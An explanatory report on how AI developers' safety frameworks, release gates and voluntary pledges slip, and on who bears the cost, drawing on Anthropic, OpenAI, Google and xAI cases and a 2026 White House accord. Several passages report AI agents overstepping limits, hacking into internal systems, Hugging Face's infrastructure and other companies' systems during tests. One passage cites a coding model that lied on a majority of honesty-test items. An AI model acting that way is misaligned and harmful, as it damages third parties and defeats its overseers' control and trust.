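# Who bears the cost when AI safety timelines and commitments slip

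## What AI developers promise and who can pay when a promise slips

Companies that build the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, publicly announce what safety work they will do and often by when. They promise to test a model for dangerous abilities before selling it, to finish a security project by some date, or to hold a model back until certain protections work. These promises slip, as the schedules of most large engineering projects do. Nearly all of them began as voluntary, though California and the European Union now attach legal duties to some.

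AI developers make most of their safety promises in a *safety framework*, a published policy on how they test their models for severe risks and what protections they apply. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI calls its own the Preparedness Framework. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, counted twelve companies with such a policy in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). A framework covers every model a company builds. For information on a single model, outsiders turn to its *system card* (some companies call it a model card), a report the developer publishes at release on the model's abilities, tests and risks.

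Much of a framework consists of if-then commitments. In an example from the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), if a model can meaningfully help novices make and use chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, the developer will add stronger security, controls on use and real-time monitoring. The model may gain that capability before the developer has these safeguards ready, and someone has to bear the cost of the delay.

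### The kinds of promise

A *dated commitment* is a promise to finish a stated piece of safety work by a stated date. Anthropic publishes a list of them in its Frontier Safety Roadmap. One entry sets a target of 1 January 2027 for a system that investigates misuse of its models with little or no human involvement. A pledge of resources commits a developer to provide an input without specifying a result. In 2023, for example, OpenAI pledged a share of its computing power to safety research.

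Other promises are triggered by an event. Google's framework commits the company to new evaluations whenever an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". This is only a promise to test, so Google still decides when to release. Gallagher examined the promise in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written for the Midas Project, a watchdog group.

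A *release gate* is a stricter promise that bars the developer from releasing a model, or training it further, until it has finished stated safety work. OpenAI's framework bars the release of any model that reaches "High" capability in a tracked field, such as cybersecurity, until the company has "sufficiently minimized" the risk. At the next level up, "Critical", the safeguards must be in place during development too. METR found some condition for halting release in nine of the twelve policies and for halting development in eight. But *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reports that most frameworks hedge their pause commitments with phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate", which leave the decision largely to the developer.

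### The ways a promise slips

A *slip* is any failure to deliver a commitment as first stated. The simplest kind is a delay. OpenAI published the system card for Deep Research, its research tool, weeks after releasing it. Google told reporters on 2 April 2025 that a model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro was "forthcoming", and Fortune (2025) found a week later that Google still had not published it. In both cases, people were using the model before they could read about its risks.

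A developer can also drop a promise. One of Anthropic's goals, due on 1 October 2026, included checking a representative sample of its training data against the document that describes how its model Claude should behave. *Previous goals* records that the company retired the goal eighteen days after the deadline. Anthropic had run the check, found nothing that its existing reviews had missed, and stopped running it routinely. It had done other parts of the goal, though it had stress-tested its safety arguments less extensively than it intended. Retiring the goal may well be a sensible use of staff time, but outsiders have only the company's word for that.

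A developer redefines a promise when it changes the terms and then measures itself against the new ones. Anthropic's original policy called for evaluations every three months. Anthropic finished one round three days late, and in October 2024 it extended the interval to six months, arguing that rushing makes the tests worse. Moving a deadline has the same effect. Phase 1 of an Anthropic project on extreme security was due on 15 May 2026. Ten days before then, the company moved the deadline to 30 September because it wanted the same people to work on a broader security effort that it thought would do more good. The archive now lists the goal as completed on time, on 30 September. Readers have to check the older entry to see that the work finished four and a half months later than first promised.

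Finally, a developer can meet a promise only in form. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, xAI and other companies agreed to publish safety frameworks by the following summit in France. In February 2025, xAI published a draft that Gallagher describes as largely placeholders. *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now* (Çelebi, 2025) reports that the company then missed the 10 May deadline it had set itself for finalising the document. The fuller version (xAI, 2025) is dated 20 August, 102 days after that deadline. The same promise can therefore slip in more than one way, and a version with little substance tends to come first because publishing it technically meets the deadline.

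### Who can bear the cost

The developer can pay, through lost sales while it waits or through a fine. California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to follow the frameworks they publish. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, put the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation.

Staff bear some of the burden. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's first policy, said that it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities" (quoted in Gallagher). He does not think the company made unreasonable decisions as a result. But employees who run the tests and sign off on them feel that pressure, and any who object take a further risk. This is presumably why Anthropic has an anti-retaliation policy for staff who report breaches.

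Investors can lose money if their shares fall in value. WIRED reported that several AI safety groups sent a letter while SpaceX, which had bought xAI, was preparing to go public. The letter warned that xAI's poor safety record could complicate investors' view of the combined company. This was a prediction by groups that wanted it to come true.

Customers wait longer for improvements or get a product that works less smoothly. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a year-long safety pause that pushes back all later progress by the same amount, so customers get every upgrade twelve months later than they otherwise would. Disruption to their work is a smaller burden. Before releasing its model Astra in September 2026, OpenAI warned users in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the new safety checks would sometimes slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including work by people defending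 computer systems.

Some of the costs may fall on people who never bought anything from the developer. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents breached internal systems during a test and hacked into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face is a third party in the ordinary legal sense, an identifiable company that can add up its losses and seek compensation. The public is in a worse position. If a missing safeguard makes a catastrophe slightly more likely for three months and no catastrophe follows, everyone has borne a risk without a loss they can claim for. If the catastrophe does happen, the damages could exceed what the developer can pay.

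### The same delay under two rules

Which of these people bears the loss depends mostly on whether the product's release has to wait until the promise is kept. Suppose a developer expects a new model to earn $100 million a month and has promised a safeguard against misuse, but the safeguard will take three months longer than planned.

| | Under a release gate | Under a dated commitment |
|---|---|---|
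| When the model goes on sale | Three months late | On time |
| What the developer earns in those months | Nothing | $300 million |
| What customers get | A three-month wait | The model, without the safeguard |
| What everyone else gets | No added risk from the release | Three months of added risk |

Late safety work is the developer's problem if the developer has promised not to release the product until that work is done, but if it has only promised a safeguard by a certain date, the product ships anyway and the delay becomes a problem for whoever the safeguard was meant to protect.

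The $300 million is an upper figure for lost sales of this one model. The developer loses that much if a successor will replace the model on a fixed day, because it never recovers the three months of sales. If the successor also slips by three months, the developer collects the same earnings later. For a model with a one-year life and a 10% annual discount rate, that delay costs about $27 million. The loss is larger if competitors win over customers in the meantime. Even the $27 million loss is considerably worse for the developer than missing its dated commitment, which brings some embarrassment unless a law, a contract or a court adds a penalty. One maximum California fine would add the equivalent of about seven hours of the model's earnings.

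This changes behaviour before any deadline is missed. If a month's delay really loses it a month of sales, a developer behind a gate should be willing to spend up to $100 million to get the safeguard working a month sooner, so it has reason to start early, hire more people and question optimistic schedules. Under the dated commitment, with a single $1 million fine as the only penalty, it should be willing to spend at most $1 million to save the same month. Announcing an optimistic date also brings it credit that day, and missing the date costs it only the fine.

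A gate is not always the better rule. Suppose the missing safeguard would prevent $5 million of expected harm a month. A gate stops the release, so the developer gives up $100 million of earnings each month, and customers lose whatever the model was worth to them, to avoid a much smaller loss. If the safeguard would instead prevent $500 million of expected harm a month, a dated commitment still allows the release, and the developer earns $100 million a month while other people bear five times as much in expected damage. Under either rule, the outcome is the same however large the expected harm is. Nobody can measure that harm well for a new model, so the choice of rule is largely a choice about who bears the uncertainty.

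A gate also creates a financial incentive for dishonesty. If $300 million depends on whether the safeguard is ready, somebody will be tempted to call it ready, or to find that the model was never dangerous enough to need it. Karnofsky described this pressure. The more a gate costs the developer, the more important it is that someone outside the company makes these judgments.

Developers do sometimes delay training or releases over safety concerns. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and kept one large training run on hold until 28 August 2026 while it set higher security requirements. It also delayed parts of Astra's development and release because it thought the model might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. On 1 September it confirmed that Astra had reached that level and judged its safeguards sufficient. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI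 says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that the model went to a limited set of organisations two days later, with wider access to follow within days. On 28 September, CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reported that OpenAI had decided against releasing the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar". These were real delays to valuable products, and they are evidence that a developer will sometimes stop itself. They are weaker evidence that the safety rule would have stopped a developer that wanted to go ahead, because OpenAI wrote the rule, ran the tests and announced the result each time.

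### What to ask of any arrangement

Fines, lawsuits, gates and outside approvals each assign the cost of a slip to someone, and the same five questions apply to all four.

The trigger for a consequence can be an event anyone can observe, such as a calendar date or a product launch, or a judgement the parties can dispute afterwards, such as a finding that a model has "High" capability. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it had classified as High for cybersecurity. The Midas Project argued that this classification required safeguards against the model acting against its instructions. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that those safeguards applied only to models that could also work on their own for long stretches, an ability it had no robust way to measure.

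Who decides? In the Codex dispute OpenAI did, because no independent body existed to settle the matter before the model shipped.

Any account of who bears the burden of a slipped promise has to identify the people who end up with it, who are often not those named in the rule. A company's shareholders may end up paying its fine, and a delay imposed on a developer also delays its customers.

If a developer can easily change its promise, the answers to the other questions matter little. A company facing an expensive requirement can publish a new version of its policy without it, as Anthropic did in February 2026 with its earlier commitment to pause. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, compared successive versions of seven developers' frameworks and found that 75% of the material changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document.

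Making a developer pay for missing a date is meant to lead it to set a more realistic one next time. The developer may instead choose a date so late that it cannot miss, or write "may consider" where it used to write "will". Because developers can choose late dates, a promise kept early is also hard to interpret. Anthropic gave itself until January 2027 to build an automated system that finds ways around its safeguards at least as well as outside testers do, and said it had only moderate confidence of succeeding. It finished on 6 October 2026, 87 days ahead. An outsider can't tell from the date alone whether the research went unusually well or the deadline was comfortable.

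## Public pledges with no enforcer

Most of the promises that AI developers have made to governments and the public have no regulator to enforce them and no fine for breaking them. The only penalty is a damaged reputation, and a developer suffers that only if someone notices the broken promise, the people it depends on find out, and those people respond in a way that harms it. Staff can resign, customers and investors can leave, and governments can stop taking the developer's word and pass a law.

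All of these conditions have to hold at once, so the expected penalty shrinks quickly. Suppose that keeping a pledge would cost a developer $50 million. If outsiders have an even chance of noticing a breach, and half of the breaches they notice get serious coverage, that coverage has to cost the company more than $200 million before breaking the pledge costs more than keeping it. If nobody outside the company can check the pledge, the expected penalty for breaking it is zero, however angry people would be if they knew.

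Governments still ask for such pledges, and they have reasons to. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that companies can try different ways of meeting a voluntary promise, pursue goals other than minimising legal risk, and use one approach across countries with different laws. They also note that a company may do only part of what it promised, or do it in a way nobody can verify, while the announcement gives the public the impression that someone is dealing with the problem.

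### OpenAI's pledge of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a new team, Superalignment, to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It promised this work "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Compute, or computing power, in practice means time on the specialised chips that train and run AI models. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024.

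For *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) spoke to half a dozen people familiar with the Superalignment team's work, and all of them said the team never received close to 20%. It got a much smaller share through OpenAI's ordinary budget, which the company revises every quarter. Researchers can also ask for extra chips between budget rounds, but senior managers routinely turned down the team's requests. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

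How far the company fell short depends on how one reads the pledge. One of Kahn's sources said nobody gave the team a clear way to calculate the 20%, and suggested several possible ways.

| Reading of the pledge | Share of the July 2023 compute due in the first year |
|---|---|
| 20% in each of the four years | 20% |
| 5% in each of the four years | 5% |
| Very little for three years, then most of it in the fourth | 1% or 2% |

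A team that received 2% in its first year would have had a tenth of what it was due on the most generous reading of the pledge, but would have been exactly on schedule on the least generous. The pledge also covered only the compute OpenAI had secured "to date" in July 2023, so if OpenAI now has ten times as much, the 20% comes to 2% of its present total. The four years run until July 2027, so OpenAI can still maintain that it isn't late.

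There is also a dispute about who should have received the compute. In 2024 a group of US senators asked OpenAI whether it would honour the pledge. OpenAI replied that it was still doing so, and that it had always intended the compute for safety work across the whole company. The original announcement partly supports this reading, because OpenAI called the new team its main bet but said it expected many other teams to contribute. But OpenAI had made the promise about one problem, the control of superintelligent systems. "AI safety" is far broader and could include routine work such as teaching today's chatbots to refuse harmful requests. If OpenAI can count all of that work, it can reach 20% of its 2023 compute fairly easily. OpenAI did not say in its reply how much compute it had allocated so far.

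Outsiders could not have noticed this slip, because only people inside OpenAI knew how many chips the team had. Those people had strong reasons to keep quiet. Kahn reports that OpenAI required departing employees to sign agreements that let it take back shares they had already earned if they criticised the company, and that those who refused to sign would lose the shares anyway. His sources spoke anonymously for fear of losing their shares or their jobs. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that he had not known about the provision, that the company had never enforced it, and that it was rewriting the paperwork.

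The shortage became public when Jan Leike, who co-led the team, resigned and wrote that his group had been "sailing against the wind" and struggling for compute. By then it was too late for publicity to help the project. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, publicly thanked Leike and wrote that the company needed to keep improving its safety work to match the stakes.

The team's roughly 25 remaining members lost their project, and OpenAI moved them to other work. They had published one notable result, in December 2023, on getting a weaker AI model to control a stronger one, but one source told Kahn that the lack of chips had held back their more ambitious ideas. If that research would have made later models safer, everyone affected by those models has lost something too, though nobody can measure how much.

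OpenAI itself mostly lost people. Leike and his co-lead, Ilya Sutskever, left, and at least six other safety researchers from various teams had gone in the preceding months. They did not all leave over compute. Sutskever had voted to fire Altman the previous November and never returned to work after the staff forced Altman's reinstatement. Still, losing respected researchers hurts a company that competes for them, and it is the clearest sign in this case that reputation had any effect. But the departures also removed the people who would have pressed the company to keep its word. Kahn's sources said that Sutskever had been the only person on the team with enough standing in the company to win it computing power.

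### The Seoul commitments and xAI's deadline

A promise to publish something by a certain day, such as the Seoul promise to publish safety frameworks, is much easier to check. Sixteen organisations made the Seoul promise in May 2024, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, Mistral of France and Zhipu of China. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text. Each framework was to set thresholds at which a severe risk becomes intolerable, and to explain how the company would stay below them. The signatories also accepted a kind of release gate, agreeing that in the extreme case they would not develop or deploy a model at all if they could not bring its risks under the threshold.

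The text has no penalty clause, and each company assesses for itself whether its risks are below the threshold. The signatories also reserved the right to change their approach as the science develops, provided they explain the change publicly. This allowance is sensible in a young field, but Anthropic and others later used it to rewrite their policies.

xAI finished its framework 102 days after its own deadline of 10 May 2025. Anyone with a calendar could see this, and watchdogs and reporters did see it and wrote about it. xAI carried on regardless. In July, with the framework still overdue, it released Grok 4, its most capable model at the time. The Seoul text did not tie the one to the other, so being late with the safety policy did not cost the company a single day of sales.

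Unlike many others, the August framework did include a numerical threshold. As Gallagher describes it, xAI would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. One week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model that scored 71.9%. The company said the threshold did not apply because it had designed the model for coding. Gallagher replies that the danger of losing control of a model is arguably greater when it works as an agent, carrying out tasks on its own, as coding models often do. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%, just under the limit.

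xAI might have had a decent case for a separate rule for coding models. It would have been a better case had the company made it before it had a model to release that failed the general one. The episode also shows why reputation is a poor guide to who deserves blame. Critics could catch xAI because it had published a number and then a score to compare with it. A company that promises to keep dishonesty "appropriately low" can release the same model and give its critics nothing to quote. If bad press is the only penalty, a developer can avoid most of it by being vague.

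### Late and missing system cards

At the White House in July 2023, Google and other leading developers promised to publish a report on every major public release of a model more powerful than the existing state of the art. The reports were to cover safety tests, significant limitations, effects on society and the results of attempts to make the model misbehave. Google made similar promises to the G7 group of rich democracies that October and later in Seoul. Developers usually keep these promises by publishing system cards.

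Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a model card. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, asked the company why. A spokesperson promised that a card was "forthcoming" and said that Google had tested the model before release, but did not answer when asked whether the British or American government AI testing institutes had examined it. Google had given the British institute earlier Gemini models to evaluate.

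A company's answer that its report is "forthcoming" is hard to dispute because the promises specified what the report would contain but not when it would be published. People who think a system card should help users and governments judge a model before they rely on it will consider the card late if it is not out when the model is released. A company can read the same promise as one to publish eventually. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, told Nolan and Kahn that if companies keep failing to meet such basic promises, lawmakers will have to write requirements that companies cannot shirk. For a large company, this threat of regulation may be the most serious consequence of bad publicity. The threat works slowly, however, and a law also burdens companies that kept their promises.

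xAI went further with Grok 4 and published no system card at all with the release. It had never signed the 2023 White House pledges, but in Seoul it had promised to report its models' capabilities and limitations. The company did not respond when Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, asked whether a card existed. Dan Hendrycks, a director of the Center for AI Safety who advises xAI, denied that the company had done no safety testing. He said that it had run tests for dangerous capabilities, and gave no results. Samuel Marks, a researcher at the rival developer Anthropic, called the lack of reporting "reckless" and wondered which tests xAI had run and whether it had run them properly.

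About a week before Nolan's article, an earlier version of Grok had begun praising Adolf Hitler in public, and xAI apologised. When Grok 4 turned out to have similar problems, the company said it had investigated at once, changed the model's instructions and published the details. xAI thus responded to embarrassment within days when users could see and share the problem. The missing document concerned risks that had not materialised and drew criticism mainly from specialists, and the company did not reply.

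In February 2026 Google faced a subtler dispute over whether it owed the public a new report. It had released an update to Deep Think, a mode in which Gemini 3 spends longer on hard problems. The update scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, against 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. That gain looks like the "material increase in performance" after which Google has promised new evaluations. Gallagher's organisation, the Midas Project, asked whether Google had published any. A spokesperson answered that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. When asked again, the company said that it had also done additional evaluations, and that these confirmed the update was safe to launch.

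A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that the new Deep Think had been running on this model since the update, in which case people used an unannounced model for a week while Google pointed to tests of the previous one. The scores and timing make this inference reasonable, but outsiders cannot confirm it. Google may also have run every test its framework requires without publishing the results, which would have left the public less informed but no less safe.

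A week's delay in publishing a model card matters little if the tests behind it were sound, but if they were flawed, the model's users bear the risk and the delay keeps them from finding out. Google kept the model on sale throughout, so the delay did not cost it any revenue.

### Scoring companies on what they disclose

Reporters and watchdogs tend to find the breaches that interest them. Checking every company against every promise would be fairer, and Wang and colleagues attempted this for the 2023 White House pledges. Seven companies signed the pledges in July 2023, eight more in September, and Apple in July 2024. The pledges contain eight commitments, including testing models for dangerous abilities, sharing information about risks, protecting the models from theft, helping people recognise AI-made content and publishing reports.

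The commitments are too loosely worded to score directly. One, for example, asks companies to empower their trust and safety teams. So the researchers took 30 phrases from the text and turned each into a yes-or-no indicator, with two to seven for each commitment. For all 480 pairs of company and indicator, they looked for evidence that the company itself had published by the end of 2024. They read policies, model cards, blog posts and research papers, and used an AI search tool to find documents they had missed. A company scored 1 if the evidence showed that it had done what the indicator describes, and 0 if the evidence did not show this or they found none.

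The average score was 52%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The six highest scorers, all at 60% or more, were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. Companies that signed earlier also tended to score higher.

Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The average score was 17%, and eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero. The other five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) had evidence for about half of the three indicators.

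A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. A company with excellent security could score zero because it withheld details that might help thieves. The companies promised disclosure only in the commitment on public reporting. Some signatories also do little model development, so they had few weights to protect. The 17% is therefore strong evidence that the public cannot tell whether companies neglected security, but only weak evidence that they did.

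A high score needs the same caution. The researchers left out leaks and press reports, partly to be fair to the companies, so what Kahn's sources told him about Superalignment could not count against OpenAI, which scored highest. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that companies control their own results by deciding what to publish. The scores also cannot show whether the pledges changed what companies did. OpenAI and Anthropic might have tested their models for dangerous abilities without any promise to the White House. The researchers ask for future pledges to come with reports that would help settle this, such as an account after six months of what each company has done about each commitment.

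The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against catastrophic risks from AI, publishes the AI Safety Index, which relies more on judgement. For the July 2026 edition, seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public policies, research, press reports and a survey of the companies. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, Anthropic came first with a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, while xAI, Mistral and China's DeepSeek failed. xAI dropped from fourth place to seventh.

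The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or removed earlier promises to pause development if their models came near certain danger thresholds, which the reviewers called "moving the goalposts". This is the most useful finding in the index because readers can check it by comparing old policies with new ones. The letter grades are more subjective. The panel includes several researchers who are deeply worried about advanced AI, such as Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and a panel of sceptics would presumably have graded differently. None of the three failing companies responded to the survey, which may partly explain their low grades. Mistral objected that the method penalises companies that publish their model weights, and said its business customers can build in whatever safety controls they need.

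Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that the survey was already affecting discussions inside the companies, and pointed out that five of the nine had now completed it, when at first hardly any showed interest. He has an obvious reason to think so, but answering a long questionnaire takes staff time, and a company that did not care about its grade would not bother. However, a company can improve its grade by answering the survey while it weakens its promise to pause, and the four that the reviewers criticised for weakening theirs still took the top four places. Someone who chooses between AI companies on safety can only compare them with each other, so when all the leading companies loosen a promise together, none loses customers to a stricter rival.

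### The White House accord of 2026

By September 2026 the whole AI industry had a reputation problem. OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their AI agents had hacked into other companies' systems. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% thought it would be good to slow AI development. On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of several companies responded with another voluntary pledge.

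Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, gives its formal name as the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Each company is to take four steps:

- put "robust internal controls" on its models, including controls to stop them hacking into systems
- have an internal team monitor the models and deal with the risks it finds
- bring in an independent external auditor to assess whether the controls work
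- set up a committee of its board of directors to review what the internal team and the auditor report

*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists the signatories as Trump, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, and Elon Musk of SpaceX and xAI. Microsoft and Amazon, which had signed the 2023 pledges, are not on the list. xAI had missed its Seoul deadline and released Grok 4 without a system card, but the government still accepted new promises from Musk, its founder, at the White House thirteen months after the company finally published its framework.

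The accord has no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding". He also argued, as quoted by Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*, that the companies will police each other because they are at stake if something goes wrong. He has a point, since competitors have the expertise to spot a skipped test, and Marks's criticism of Grok 4 shows that their employees will sometimes speak up. But a rival cannot inspect another company's controls, and a company with gaps in its own record has good reason not to criticize anyone else's. If something does go badly wrong, the company responsible may also lose much less than everyone else.

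Outside opinion on the accord was divided. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told Rugaber and colleagues that it balanced regulation with the freedom to innovate, including on safety. His colleague Robin Jia was sceptical of relying so heavily on self-policing. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomed the accord as a path towards a standard for self-regulation but said it left other questions unanswered. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks, because the American public bears the costs of the developers' unsafe decisions.

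The White House is the obvious candidate to enforce the accord, but Trump has said that he would never stifle the technology. The accord itself contains only a suggestion that it may "make sense to codify these steps" later. Brockman and his wife also gave $25 million in 2025 to a political fund aligned with the president, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). These facts don't prove that the government would overlook a breach, but companies will consider them when deciding how much effort to put into the accord.

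The administration has followed up on the accord, whereas nobody created a way to monitor what the companies did under the 2023 pledges. In mid-October its AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, formally adopted a charter (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). It also told developers to report incidents of rogue behaviour by their models and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The accord itself had no dates, but the White House published some on 3 December, after the task force met with the six companies (listed in Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

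| Due | What each company will do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up an in-house team to watch over its models' safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a dated roadmap for building technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards of its own for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene an independent committee of the board to check compliance |

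This turns general intentions into dated commitments, with the first deadlines falling just 93 days after the signing. It partly provides the precision that Wang and colleagues wanted, though the dates are mostly for starting work. A company has to hire its auditor by 31 December, but as Stan points out, the auditor has no deadline for finishing. The board committee's meeting is only an aim.

The accord also does not define an independent auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls this a critical gap. Two companies could keep the same promise even if one had a thorough audit and the other had a narrow one by a firm that helped design the controls it was checking. She wants minimum qualifications for auditors, disclosure of conflicts of interest and reports that state what the auditor did not examine. Desai runs a firm that sells AI audits and would gain from stricter rules about who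 may perform them. But she is right that a developer has little reason to pick the auditor most likely to find problems when it chooses the auditor, pays it and sets the scope of its work.

The pledges remain voluntary, and a company that misses a date will face no fine and perhaps little publicity. The roadmap is the only one of the five items that the companies have promised to announce, so anyone who wants to know in January whether a developer has hired its auditor may have to ask the developer.

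## Safety policies that the developer can rewrite

A safety framework is more detailed than a pledge made at a summit, so outsiders can check it more easily. But the company that wrote it can change it. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the safety policy, propose changes, and the board of directors approves them. The board must consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company, but it does not need the trust's consent. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) also requires the company to publish each new version, with a list of changes, by the day it takes effect. The company therefore can't keep changes secret, but outsiders may have no time to object before they take effect.

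Anthropic issued nine versions of its safety policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. Many of the changes were minor, and some added oversight. The most disputed changes removed promises that might have forced the company to wait.

### The release gate of 2023

The first version grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 covered the chatbots of the time, and ASL-3 covered models that could help people with fairly ordinary technical training make biological or chemical weapons. If a model reached a new level before the matching safeguards were ready, the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models", according to the original wording quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (May 2025) still described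 the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate protection.

Anthropic says its safety policy worked by requiring it to develop safeguards before launching a model. To meet the ASL-3 standard, the company built increasingly accurate classifiers, programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers, and it switched on the full set of safeguards in May 2025. Anthropic says it did this at a reasonable cost, so the policy was never tested in the hard case, where the safeguards cost more than the company wants to pay.

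The policy also had an escape clause, in a footnote. Williams and Freund trace its history in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the research group GovAI. At first, Anthropic could loosen its limits only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help prevent. The second version, from October 2024, let Anthropic loosen them if a rival had passed one of the policy's danger thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. This exception was far broader, because careless rivals are much more common than imminent catastrophes. A writer on the forum LessWrong had already argued, in *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit*, that the company's presentation was misleading, because the policy did not strictly require a pause and Anthropic was unlikely to make one.

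### The promise to define the next level

Tests for a safety level are only useful if the company defines them before a model reaches that level. Anthropic had therefore promised to define the tests for each level by the time it developed models at the level below, so it would have to define the ASL-4 tests by the time it had an ASL-3 model. On 31 March 2025, it dropped this promise in version 2.1 of its safety policy. Less than two months later it activated its ASL-3 safeguards, and critics objected that the company had dropped the obligation just as it was coming due.

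Anthropic's reason was that dangerous abilities develop unevenly. A model might be close to one threshold in biology and far from another in AI research. The company promised instead to reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. It also continued to describe future dangers, adding a threshold for models that help state weapons programmes and splitting its threshold for automated AI research in two. But it never clearly defined the ASL-4 safeguards, as Williams and Freund point out, so outsiders could not work out how much the next stage would cost the company or how long it might take. The new promise is also much easier to keep, since a company can reconsider a list without changing it.

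Anthropic made a second change on 14 May, the same month it activated ASL-3, when it excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that its ASL-3 security had to withstand. It argued that the main danger was large numbers of people getting round the model's safeguards, and that the few employees able to steal a model added little to that danger. This may well be correct, but a company would publish the same amendment whether it was correcting a mistake or weakening a standard it was about to have to meet.

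### Why Anthropic dropped the unilateral pause

Version 3.0, of 24 February 2026, went much further. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally and divided its safeguards into those it plans to adopt whatever its competitors do and those it recommends for the whole industry. The stricter safeguards, including security strong enough to stop most foreign governments from stealing a model, became recommendations for the whole industry.

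The main justification is a collective-action problem, in which each party would accept a restriction if the others did too, but loses by accepting it alone. The total risk from AI depends on every leading developer. If Anthropic stopped while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research and influence the rest. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead."

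Anthropic also described two practical problems. The first was that its tests could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold. Models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could not argue that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that it was high. Laboratory trials might have settled the question, but more powerful models were available by the time the trials finished. The second problem was that higher levels might need some protection that no company could provide alone. Anthropic cited a study by the think tank RAND that described its own top security standard as "currently not possible". The company could have defined the higher levels so loosely that it was sure to comply, but it said that it preferred to change the policy openly.

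Whether a lone pause backfires depends on how other developers respond. Suppose four developers each add one unit of risk. If one stops, the total falls to three, so the pause does harm only if it raises the others' combined risk by more than a third. That could happen if they had been copying the paused company's safeguards and using its research. Anthropic offered no estimate of this effect when it announced the change. Any developer that wants to continue can also point to the others and argue that pausing alone would backfire.

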